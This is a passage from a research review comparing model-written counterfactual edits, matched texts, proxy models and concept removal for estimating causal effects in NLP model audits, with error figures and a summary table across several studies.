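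The ranking reversed on this reference. Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.55, while five matching methods had errors between 0.34 and 0.51. Toker and colleagues also measured how often each method correctly ordered two changes by their effect on each possible output. The best matching method was right 74% of the time, while Gemini's edits were right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing.

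Toker and colleagues argue that benchmarks like CEBaB reward language models for imitating human editors, not for estimating effects correctly. This is plausible, but their own test favours matching in several ways:

- GPT-4o wrote the matched texts as well as the reference texts, whereas Gemini wrote the edits. Differences between the two models' styles therefore count only against the edits.
- The matching methods averaged three matches for each case.
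- The best matching method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task as one of the audited models, which is also a DeBERTa. For that model, its error was 0.16 and that of the edits 0.50. For GPT-4o, the errors were much closer, at 0.48 and 0.58.
- Gemini had to guess how a change in one attribute would affect the others, because it never saw the equations. Its instructions matter less than one might expect. In a trial on the personal statements, telling it to keep all other attributes fixed gave an error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.57 from the instructions used in the main test.

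The reference texts have faults too. A known causal model determines which attributes should change, but a language model still has to put them into words. In a published example, the male nurse is called James and the interviewer greets him by name, but the female version has no name. The equations don't include names, so this is an off-target change that GPT-4o introduced. When people checked the personal statements, they could find or infer only 84.7% of the attribute values that the texts were supposed to convey.

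### The direct comparisons side by side

| What was compared | Data | Reference | Average error | Closest to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reviews and methods that use activations (Abraham and colleagues) | Restaurant reviews | Human edits | Size: 0.44 for matching, 0.56 to 0.78 for the others | Matching on size, but a tie with INLP on direction |
| Model-written edits and matched reviews (Gat and colleagues) | Restaurant reviews | Human edits | 0.28 to 0.32 for edits, 0.52 to 0.70 for matching | Model-written edits |
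| Proxy models and GPT-3's edits (Wu and colleagues) | Restaurant reviews | Human edits | Similar when both learned from human edits | Proxy models, usually by a little |
| Model-written edits and matched tweets (Gat and colleagues) | Political tweets | GPT-4's edits | 0.39 for edits, 0.59 to 0.66 for matching | Model-written edits |
| Model-written edits and matched texts (Toker and colleagues) | Interviews, posts and statements | Known causal model | 0.55 for edits, 0.34 to 0.51 for matching | Matching |
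| Removing a concept from activations, model-written edits and matched texts (Toker and colleagues) | Posts about symptoms | Known causal model | 0.65 for removal, 0.67 for edits, 0.36 to 0.52 for matching | Matching |

Errors can be compared only within a row, and even in the last row, Toker and colleagues tested removal on fewer models than the other methods.

In all three comparisons between model-written edits and matched texts, the winning method produced its texts in much the same way as the reference was produced. Edits won when the reference was an edit, and matching won when GPT-4o had generated both the reference and the candidates from lists of attributes. This is clearest in the tweets, where GPT-4's reference edit made one author a farmer by placing her "out in the fields". ChatGPT, from the same company, may well portray farmers the same way. Gat and colleagues also made matching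 harder in this comparison by allowing only tweets on a different political subject.

These results therefore don't establish which method is best in general. If an auditor wants the direct effect of an attribute in a short text, a careful edit by a person or a model is probably a closer counterfactual than a single matched text, which differs in too many other ways. Matching has an advantage for total effects because real cases already include the consequences of the attribute, although they also include every unlabelled difference that accompanies it.

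None of the comparisons included steering that adds a vector to the activations. Removing a concept is a different operation, so we can infer little from its high error about switching "male" to "female". The comparisons also didn't evaluate human edits as a method, because those edits were the reference and so had zero error by definition.

Researchers could fill both gaps with Toker and colleagues' texts. Human editors would change James's sex in his interview, once with the instruction to leave everything else alone and once with the equations, so they knew which other facts should change. Steering an open model while it read the original interview would give a third estimate. To measure the direct effect, the researchers would need new reference texts in which the department stays the same.
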